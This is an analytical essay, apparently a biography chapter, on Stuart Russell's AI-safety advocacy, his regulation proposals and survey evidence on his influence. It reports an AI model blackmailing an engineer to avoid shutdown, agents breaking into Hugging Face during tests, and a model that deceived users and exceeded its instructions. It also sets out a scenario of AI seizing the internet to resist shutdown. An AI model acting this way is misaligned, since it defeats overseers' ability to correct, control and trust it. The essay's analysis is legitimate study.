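In early 2022 Russell still wanted to make AI safe by building a better kind of AI. In the abstract of *If We Succeed*, he predicts that the standard model will become "progressively untenable" in the real world, and he again proposes machines that are uncertain about their objectives. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Within months companies were spending billions of dollars on large language models, which his remedy did not fit.

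In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also added an afterword to *Human Compatible* that year. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 130,000 people have signed it.

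No company publicly agreed to the six-month pause. Russell points out that nobody released a more powerful system in those six months anyway, according to *A Billion-Chamber Roulette Wheel*, an ESG University blog post about one of his interviews. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the letter was about training, which outsiders can't see, and OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

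In 2015 Russell had told AI researchers that he wanted their work to continue, which is hard to reconcile with signing a call for a prohibition. He said at the time of the call that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the call's condition about scientific consensus but not its condition about public support, which would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

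### What he asked the Senate for

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he asked the government to license AI providers and to register their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs. He also wanted a new federal agency that could write rules as the field changed, because Congress could not pass a new law for every new kind of system. The European Union, for example, had just needed to add a section on language models to its draft AI Act because the drafters had not had them in mind. He also called for an international body to coordinate the rules.

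Some people had told Russell that AI was impossible to regulate. He answered that governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, and that food-safety experts had told him there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. A restaurant needs about ten permits, and some 50,000 restaurants open in the United States every year.

In all these industries, he argued, the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible," he said, "so be it." But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. So he proposed starting with behaviour that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping people make biological weapons or defaming a real person. Any system that did one of these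 things would have to come off the market immediately.

That December he went further in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* for a Senate forum (Russell, 2023). He called such behaviours "red lines" and wanted developers to prove beforehand that their systems would not cross them. He thought this was a minimum requirement and did not claim it would make a system safe, but he thought companies would have to learn how to control their systems to meet it.

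He also wanted every copy of an open-source system to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. However, someone with the source code can delete that part, and Russell had told the Senate in July that policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible. He proposed putting the check in the hardware instead, because only a few factories can make advanced chips. These chips would run a program only if there was evidence that it was safe, whereas today's computers run any program they haven't identified as malicious. At first the evidence could be a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the chip would check before running it. This could be practical because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

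Russell was still making this argument in late 2026. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he warns that releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may within about a year be like handing a weapon to billions of people. He wants chipmakers to build in a lock that nobody can remove, and a cryptographic stop code that a model can't crack or escape by copying itself. Chips already in use have no such lock, so even a law passed immediately would take years to have much effect.

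### Principles or time

Russell may have made this change because he thought time was running out. In 2020 he expected seriously risky AI towards the end of the century. In July 2023 he told the Senate that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect, was much closer than they had previously estimated.

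Russell's own technical opinion had changed less than theirs. In the same testimony, he said that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, including a way for machines to plan over long periods and a consistent internal model of the world. As an example, he said that people had built an observatory that detects gravitational waves from over a billion light years away, and that nobody had any idea how a language model could do anything similar. He still asked for licensing, and told the senators the story of Rutherford and Szilard to explain why they should not bet on having plenty of time.

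It is harder to tell what he thought by November 2026, when he spoke at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reported him saying that the world was one to four years from AGI. But Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reported that he cited company heads' estimates, which ran from 2027 to 2030, and added that as an outsider he did not know where the leading edge was. Since 2027 and 2030 are one and four years after 2026, Mint probably attributed the executives' forecast to him. He did seem more impressed by the systems than before, and told the audience that one from OpenAI had solved 400 of 4,000 important mathematical problems in a few days.

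Russell turned to law because of competition between companies as well as shorter timelines. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman describes interviewing him for a podcast in 2026 about why executives who fear a catastrophe keep going. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said that year that they would stop if everyone else did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Convincing the researchers at one company that Russell is right doesn't change that company's incentives, but a law that binds every company does. One chief executive, whom Russell would not name, told him that governments would act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considered that the best case.

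Russell had already shown some interest in law before ChatGPT existed. In 2015 he had cited the American ban on altering the human germline, and he had also campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons and advised the officials who first drafted the EU's AI Act.

Russell kept his view of the danger and of who should prevent it, but he seems to have shifted the burden of proof from the people worried about AI to the companies building it. The research agenda he co-wrote in 2015 compared safety work to home insurance, which people buy while carrying on as before. Since 2023 he has wanted companies to stop unless they can show that it is safe to continue. A shorter deadline makes that demand more urgent, but it doesn't by itself account for the shift.

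### New organisations

Russell also helped set up organisations for scientists who wanted such limits. With Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, he convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met near Oxford in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things. These red lines overlap with the ones Russell had given the Senate.

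The dialogues show that some eminent Chinese scientists want limits too, which partly answers the objection that American limits would only help China, though scientists can't commit their governments. Russell himself replies that losing control of an AI system would endanger every country, as the gases that damaged the ozone layer did, and that governments managed to ban those gases. The ban is some reason to hope that countries will limit AI out of self-interest, but giving up superintelligence would be a greater sacrifice because it has no substitute, whereas manufacturers found substitutes for the gases fairly quickly.

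He also co-founded and led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments on AI, and met there again a year later. The name was a small concession on his part, since he had objected in 2013 and 2015 to calling his subject ethics.

### The case against language models

Russell's earlier argument was about machines that pursue a badly specified objective. Nobody specifies an objective for a language model in that way, so he needed a different argument. He gave an early version of it to CNN (2023) that May and developed it in his Senate testimony.

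Training a model to predict text is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns to do what another intelligent being does. People usually choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading somebody to marry them. Russell thinks a model will probably learn these purposes along with the words, much as a model trained on several languages learns to keep them apart. Something in a conversation then activates one of the purposes, and the model produces words that tend to achieve it.

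His example was the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes, but the chatbot kept returning to love.

Russell considered this worse than the King Midas problem, because Midas at least knew what he had wished for. In his view, it would not help if the model had copied good human goals, because a machine should help a person get what she wants rather than want it for itself, as in the 2016 example of the coffee-making robot.

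The argument makes it plausible that models acquire goals, but doesn't establish that they do. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model might likewise represent a purpose without having it. Sydney's purpose also seems to have been shallow. Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts and then wiped the chatbot's memory, which would have done little to stop a lasting ambition. Russell himself said that the acquired goals need not be consistent, and that a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Such a model could do a lot of damage, but it is unlikely to take over the world if its aims change with every conversation.

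By November 2026 he was making the argument more strongly. He said at the summit that companies were producing "imitation humans" with a very strong instinct for self-preservation. He cited tests in which a model had information suggesting that an engineer was going to switch it off. The model searched the engineer's email, found that he had been doing something wrong, and blackmailed him.

In 2019 Russell had told LeCun that a machine would protect itself even without a survival instinct, but now he was saying that machines had acquired the instinct from humans. The blackmail fits both explanations, and it also fits a model playing the role that the story seemed to call for. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better training might remove an instinct copied from human writing, but a machine that protects itself in order to finish its job will do so as long as finishing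 the job is its goal.

At a meeting in New Delhi during the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Russell said that training language models on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe". According to Mint (2026), he was criticising companies that build more capable systems first and try to add safety afterwards. He said they could not fix the problem by "papering over" it.

He had been less categorical in 2023. In his Senate testimony, he described reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of improving safety after the fact, and said that if such methods were nuclear reactors, they would leak continuously and explode frequently. But he also listed the method alongside his own assistance games as research on AI that is safe by design, and in a footnote he called it a special case of those games. If feedback from people can be part of a safe design, then starting from a language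 model may be a bad idea but not a hopeless one. He has a good case that current methods do not guarantee safety, but he has not shown that no later training could ever be enough, as "intrinsically unsafe" implies.

### The nuclear comparison

In New Delhi Russell also compared AI with nuclear power. He said that European plants must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. Some AI companies, he said, publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 per cent, and engineers at those companies had told him it was 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

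The arithmetic doesn't work. Dividing 70 per cent by 1 in 10 million gives 7 million. He may have had another limit in mind, because ESG University reports him as saying that an acceptable risk of extinction would be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. The less strict of those limits gives exactly his range for estimates of 10 to 50 per cent:

| Estimated chance of extinction | Times above 1 in 10 million | Times above 1 in 100 million |
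|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 50 million |
| 70% | 7 million | 70 million |

He has also given different nuclear figures at different times. According to the blog, he put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year. The American nuclear regulator has long used a looser benchmark than either of his figures, about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, though a core can melt without harming anyone outside the plant.

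He also mistakenly compares an annual risk with a risk for the whole project. A 25 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.8 per cent a year. That is still nearly three million times a limit of 1 in 100 million, so correcting the mistake hardly helps the companies.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has calculated the risk of extinction from AI the way engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor meltdown. Suppose that a reactor's main pump fails once in ten years, and that the core melts only if two independent backups also fail, each of which fails once in a thousand attempts. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.001 by 0.001 gives a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. An inspector can test the pumps and check whether a single flood might disable all of them. The executives' figures for AI are personal guesses, and the 60 or 70 per cent comes from private conversations with engineers whom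 Russell did not name or count.

Russell can make his point without accurate numbers. If the builders of a power station said that it had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, no regulator would license it while checking their arithmetic. But that only shows that somebody should stop the builders, not how a careful company could ever earn a licence. The objection that nobody could meet his standard is strongest on this second question.

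A company that relied on testing would need about 30 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its system fails less than once in 10 million uses. It could run that many, but they would have to resemble the situations in which the system would later be used. Russell's own research group has shown how badly a system can fail in unfamiliar situations. Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style. Proof would avoid this problem, but a proof requires a definition, and even some of Russell's red lines are hard to define. Defamation is one example, because whether a sentence defames somebody depends on the law and on what the person did.

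Russell replies that this is the companies' problem, and that if they can't show a system is safe, they shouldn't sell it. His position is coherent, but for now it makes his licensing scheme a ban in practice, and he would do better to call it one. He also shifts between standards of safety. In 2023 he spoke of "absolute certainty", which no nuclear plant offers. In New Delhi he spoke of a maximum risk, and that September of "cast-iron guarantees".

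He also often mentions medicines, which have to meet a much lower standard. Regulators approve drugs that occasionally kill people, and drugs that nobody fully understands, if trials show that they do more good than harm. AI companies would probably be happy with that arrangement, but a sufficiently capable AI system might notice that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial is over, which a drug can't do.

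### In court and in the news

Russell testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk in *Musk v. OpenAI* in Oakland, California, on 4 May 2026. Musk accused his fellow founders of abandoning OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit, and his lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The judge had already ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. So he told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would gain a very big advantage.

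He also said that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". This was relevant background, but eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that he was not there to examine OpenAI's documents and did not show that it had broken a particular promise. The judge noted that Musk was also running a competing AI company. Critics can easily discount Russell's testimony for Musk because he was paid for it, but he had been saying most of it for years without being paid.

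That September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Russell told NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, that slowing down was the wrong way to think about it, because a car heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60 still reaches it. He wanted "a barrier across the track", which a company could pass only by demonstrating that its system was safe. He thought Amodei was really asking for this too. He was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed and that President Trump had called the risk a hoax.

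NDTV also asked him about the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices. He answered that Sam Altman was warning about it in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, Turing expected machines to take control. Russell is right that the fear is much older than the companies' share prices, though Turing is the better example, because Altman helped found OpenAI later in 2015 and presented it as a response to the danger.

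That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which plainly crossed one of Russell's red lines. They did it while OpenAI was testing them, so the barrier he had proposed at the point of sale would have come too late. Russell told NDTV that governments need guarantees that nobody can even build such systems, which implies checks before training. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI has described how a company could make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a new model. OpenAI's proposal is a company's own plan, though, and Russell wants a regulator who can refuse permission.

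OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had deceived users and exceeded its instructions in tests. Russell said, "I think it's about time," in The Information's October article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

### Frozen air and present harms

In November Russell told NDTV that people might lose control of AI slowly or quickly. The slow way is already familiar. An office worker teaches an AI system to do her job, her employer no longer needs her, and the same thing happens in governments and universities. People get less practice at thinking, become worse at it and depend on AI even more.

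Russell suggested that machines with a better knowledge of physics might kill everyone quickly. They might "turn off the sun for a few days", which would turn the Earth into a ball of frozen nitrogen and oxygen and kill everyone in about 72 hours. Or they might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would also stop the machines from rusting.

These examples help people who call the whole subject speculative. Nobody knows how to do either thing, and even without sunlight, the heat stored in the oceans would keep the air from freezing for far longer than three days. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and for many years Russell's colleague at Berkeley, told a French newspaper that October that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". The interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), also quotes him as saying that such talk is harmless behind the scenes but very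 harmful when it dominates public discussion. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on Russell's panel in New Delhi, expected no catastrophe within five years but thought that work on the risks had to start now.

Russell's defence is that chimpanzees could not have predicted nuclear weapons, so we shouldn't expect to predict what a superior intelligence would do. This is a fair reason not to demand or offer a detailed forecast, but it can't be evidence that the danger is real, because it would apply equally to any imaginary being that was clever enough.

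Russell described a better scenario at the November summit. AI systems do something harmful, such as disabling American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government tries to shut them down. To prevent this, the systems take over the internet. People could then stop them only by switching off the internet, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. Each step extends something that computers or hackers already do. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, similarly builds his case on recorded incidents. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over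 completely. Those differences are large, but researchers can look for both traits in the next incident.

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had called language models "stochastic parrots", made this complaint about the pause letter within days. The complaint is unfair to Russell's proposals, because his plan for the Senate began with urgent regulation of current problems. He asked for a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, labels on machine-made content, precise definitions of fairness, and access for researchers to the social media systems that select what billions of people see. His proposals for licensing and withdrawal from the market would also apply to a system that produces slander today.

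The complaint is more convincing about his effect on public debate. Newspapers report the most frightening thing he says, and in 2026 he said many frightening things. He also raised two problems that a minister could act on without deciding whether machines will ever remove the oxygen from the air. He told the Estonian broadcaster that chatbots flatter their users instead of telling them the truth, and that children who hand their schoolwork to machines lose the ability to think for themselves at a frightening rate.

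## What the evidence shows about his influence on researchers

AI researchers take the danger of losing control of advanced machines more seriously than they did in 2013, when Russell raised it in Beijing. People who credit him with this change may mean different things.

People who say Russell influenced AI researchers may mean that researchers first heard of the danger from him. Showing this would require asking a representative group of researchers where they first met the argument, and nobody seems to have done so. People may also mean that his standing made the subject safe to discuss. The best evidence for that would be researchers who were already worried but kept quiet, then spoke up or changed jobs because he had gone first. The strongest claim is that he changed researchers' minds. Showing that requires knowing what the same people thought before and after they met his case, and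 what they say changed their minds.

The largest body of evidence on all of these is indirect. It consists of a series of surveys in which researchers read Russell's own words and gave their opinions of them.

### His argument in the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who published at the main machine-learning conferences. In the first three, it showed some of them an extract from Russell's 2014 Edge essay. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full wording and introduces the extract as Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. The extract covers the mismatch between a machine's utility function and human values, the machine's reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and its tendency to push some variables to extremes. It ends with a reference to King Midas and the line "you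 get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Respondents then said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is compared with others in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 answers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers.

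| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom AI Impacts invited | Authors at two conferences | Authors at the same two | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |
| Replies to the whole survey | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Moderately important problem, or less | 61% | 42% | 46% |
| Very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
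| Harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The top row of answers combines three choices. In 2016, 11 per cent said it was not a real problem, 19 per cent said it was real but not important, and 31 per cent called it moderately important. By 2022 those shares had fallen to 4, 14 and 24 per cent. (The published table for 2016 labels the next answer up "an important problem", without the "very" of 2022. If the respondents also saw the milder label, the real rise was a little larger than it looks.)

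The share of respondents who called Russell's problem at least very important rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2022, then fell to 54 per cent in 2023. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next survey took place in autumn 2023, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Agreement with Russell therefore grew before AI risk became widely discussed in 2023.

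Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than took the survey. If half the respondents saw it in each round, the fall from 58 to 54 per cent is small enough to be chance. The rise from 39 to 58 per cent is too large to be chance unless only a few dozen people saw the question in 2016. The fall from 21 to 13 per cent in the share choosing the highest answer is also hard to dismiss as chance, though AI Impacts had widened the pool of people it invited. Grace and her coauthors thought the wider pool made no notable difference to opinions.

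### Who answers such surveys

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. The organisers were also close to Russell's circle. The 2016 paper includes thanks to Bostrom for inspiring the work, and its supporters included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, both of which also funded Russell.

Grace defends the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that people who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as respondents overall, a 5 per cent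 chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

This defence is convincing for the median but less convincing for some of the other figures. In 2023, 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of such machines. If most of them called Russell's problem one of the most important in the field, they made up most of the 13 per cent who did. If people with that interest were also twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in a survey, the true figure would be well below 13 per cent.

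Grace's evidence also weakens the case that Russell, or any other advocate, changed the profession's views. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject, and so had probably met few of the arguments, still gave a median of 5 per cent. They may simply have been cautious when asked about something terrible and unfamiliar. Grace and her coauthors found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Exposure to the arguments may therefore matter at the upper end, or worried people may read more about the subject.

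### Which parts they accepted

Researchers can agree that a problem is important without wanting to work on it. In 2016, 63 per cent of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable, or much less valuable, than work on other problems in AI, and only 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. In 2022 the figures were 40 and 27 per cent. Despite this big change, most of those who called the problem very important in 2022 still did not rate work on it as more valuable than the field's other work. Respondents in 2023 gave similar answers.

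*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. The post also includes a saying usually credited to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem becomes important when you have a reasonable attack on it, whatever its consequences. A researcher who shares that view can accept everything in Russell's extract and still work on something else. More than half of the respondents thought the problem was unusually hard, so the lack of a method they could use right away may have limited Russell's influence on them more than any doubts about his warning. His own method, the assistance game, was still confined to tiny artificial worlds.

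The 2023 respondents also seem to have believed one half of Russell's argument much more than the other. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals ranked highest, with 82.3 per cent calling it likely or very likely. This is roughly the King Midas problem. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. But Russell had argued that both traits follow from giving a capable machine an objective, and if the machine doesn't seek power, people can correct a bad objective.

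A smaller survey from 2025 fits this pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* covered 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Russell's point about instrumental goals. Some of the others surely knew the idea without the name, because Russell usually explains it with the example of a robot fetching coffee. Still, the idea is half of his case, and more of the experts would probably recognise the term if that case had become part of every researcher's education.

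Respondents also did not accept what he was asking for by 2023, when he signed the March letter calling for a six-month pause. That autumn, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose somewhat or much slower, but only 4.8 per cent chose much slower. About 38 per cent wanted progress to be faster than it was.

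### Why the rise is not proof of his influence

Most of the 2022 respondents had not answered the 2016 survey. The field had grown enormously, and its members tend to be new to it; the median career in the 2016 survey was six years. Newcomers could therefore account for the whole rise from 39 to 58 per cent in the share who called Russell's problem at least very important, even if no one changed their mind. If two-thirds of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and 67.5 per cent of them held that view, the overall figure would reach 58 per cent with the remaining third still at 39 per cent.

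AI Impacts went back to people who had taken part in earlier surveys, which is the right way to find out who had changed their views. But its page on the 2022 results gives no separate figures for them.

Newcomers could have got the idea from Russell as students, though probably not from the fourth edition of the textbook, which put value alignment in its opening chapter. That edition came out in 2020, and the 2022 survey covered people who published at major conferences in 2021, most of whom must have finished their introductory course years before. They more likely used the third edition, which discussed the danger on its last few pages. *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, had more time to reach them, and so did his talks.

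*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of authors from the same two conferences, conducted around the date of the book, mostly between 16 September and 13 October 2019. The median respondent gave a 2 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level machines, compared with 5 per cent in the AI Impacts rounds before and after. The surveys worded their questions differently, which is a likelier explanation for the later rise than the book, because the book would not explain the earlier fall.

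Wording strongly affects the answers to these surveys. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked some people for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The median was 5 per cent for the general question and 10 per cent for the narrower one. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such a disaster, but a definite story, like the one Russell had spent years telling, makes a disaster easier to imagine.

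The question presents the argument as Stuart Russell's, and some researchers may have agreed with it because he co-wrote their textbook. AI Impacts could have measured this effect by giving a random half of the respondents the same extract without his name. It tests alternative wordings this way on several other topics. The comparison would have provided direct evidence of how much his standing influences researchers.

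### Other explanations for the shift

Many AI researchers already thought that AI might go wrong before Russell said much in public, so they did not get the concern from him. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and found that respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level machines at about one in three. One group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and was hardly typical of the field.

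Several events that happened at about the same time could have affected the answers in 2022. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, some months before Russell's Edge essay, and made the same argument at far greater length. Hawking and Musk brought the subject wide publicity that year, and Musk donated $10 million in January 2015. AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to found CHAI that August.

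Bostrom has the strongest competing claim to the credit. His book gave the subject much of its vocabulary, and Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition to experts, rather than Russell's argument, when he wanted to show that they were not worried. Some of Russell's own thinking also depended on Bostrom's group. But many AI researchers could treat Bostrom as a philosopher commenting from outside. One of the fellows Etzioni surveyed compared him to Donald Trump, and it is hard to imagine any of them saying the same of Russell. Bostrom probably worked out the argument in detail while Russell vouched for it, and a survey can't separate the effects of the two.

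Musk and Hawking seem less likely to have persuaded specialists, who often resented outsiders telling them about their field. Their publicity may even have made some researchers more hostile. Musk's money could have had an effect without persuading anyone, because a grant lets people who are already interested stay in the field, publish, and later appear in surveys.

Progress in AI, the explanation most people would give first for the growing agreement with Russell, fits some of the figures much better than others. Agreement rose between the surveys of 2016 and 2022 and then levelled off. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority followed the same course, rising from 49 to 69 per cent by 2022 and reaching only 70 per cent in 2023. The year by which researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people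 moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in 2023. If agreement had depended on how soon researchers expected such machines, it should have stayed level until 2022 and then jumped.

A different kind of progress remains a possible cause. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers saw more and more trained systems get high scores in unintended ways, like the textbook's robot vacuum cleaner. Even systems far below human level could make the problem in Russell's extract look familiar. Support for I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, hardly grew. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct in 2016, 2022 and 2023. So something about the problem of objectives in particular persuaded researchers, rather than just a greater openness to alarming arguments about AI in general. This is the best evidence in the surveys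 for Russell's influence, although he was never the only person making the argument.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts collected answers for its most recent round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The even-chance date had moved earlier again, to 2042. The median answer to the general question about extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent.

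The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median jumps from one round number to the next when slightly more than half of the answers reach it. Over the three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. The average answer to the general question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Two years of improving language models are enough to explain "sooner than we thought" without Russell's influence.

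### What people say changed their minds

The clearest testimony to Russell's influence comes from Judea Pearl, who wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". Pearl contrasted Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with alarmists from outside the field. Thirty years earlier, Pearl's own book had persuaded Russell that he was wrong about probability.

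Pearl's statement is good evidence of Russell's influence because Pearl says that he changed his mind, names the cause, and gives Russell's standing as part of the reason. But it is a single sentence on a book jacket, where praise is usually generous. And Pearl, like Russell, made his name in probability and reasoning and has often criticised deep learning for its limits, so his change of mind is weak evidence of Russell's influence on the people who train neural networks.

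Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter of 2015, endorsed *Human Compatible* in 2019 as essential reading, and that autumn took Russell's side on several points in the Facebook argument with Yann LeCun. He clearly knew Russell's case and thought it a good one, yet he dates his own alarm to the months after ChatGPT appeared. In August 2023 he wrote on his website that he had not been paying enough attention to the possibility of losing control. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but the new systems had convinced him that it would probably take between 5 and 20 years.

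Geoffrey Hinton's account is similar. He too signed the 2015 letter, and that year he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. He pointed to what the latest language models could do. He had also come to worry that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people can't do. None of the reasons he gave involved Russell.

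Douglas Hofstadter, whose guess about slow-thinking computers Mitchell had used against Russell, also changed his mind. In a mid-2023 interview, he too pointed to the progress of AI, saying that it frightened and depressed him and that he had not expected it in his lifetime.

Pearl, Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter are all famous, so their statements are not a representative sample of researchers' views. People also can't be sure what changed their own minds. Someone who hears an argument for eight years, and then sees a machine that makes it urgent, will naturally remember the machine as what persuaded them. The record from 2019 shows that Bengio had accepted the argument before ChatGPT appeared. Otherwise, ChatGPT might have struck him as wonderful news, as it did many others. But he did not change his own work until 2023, which suggests that Russell could persuade an open-minded colleague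 that the problem was real without persuading him that it was urgent.

Interviews with less famous researchers provide little evidence about where they encountered arguments like Russell's. In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with two claims very like Russell's, that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have reason to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split over whether the argument was sound. Because Gates supplied the argument, their reactions can't show whether they had heard it before, or from whom.

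By 2025 researchers' worries had changed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors. These concerns cover what a few companies or governments might do with AI as well as what AI might do, and they owe more to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion than to Russell's King Midas analogy for machines given the wrong objective. University researchers, the group to which Russell belongs, were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

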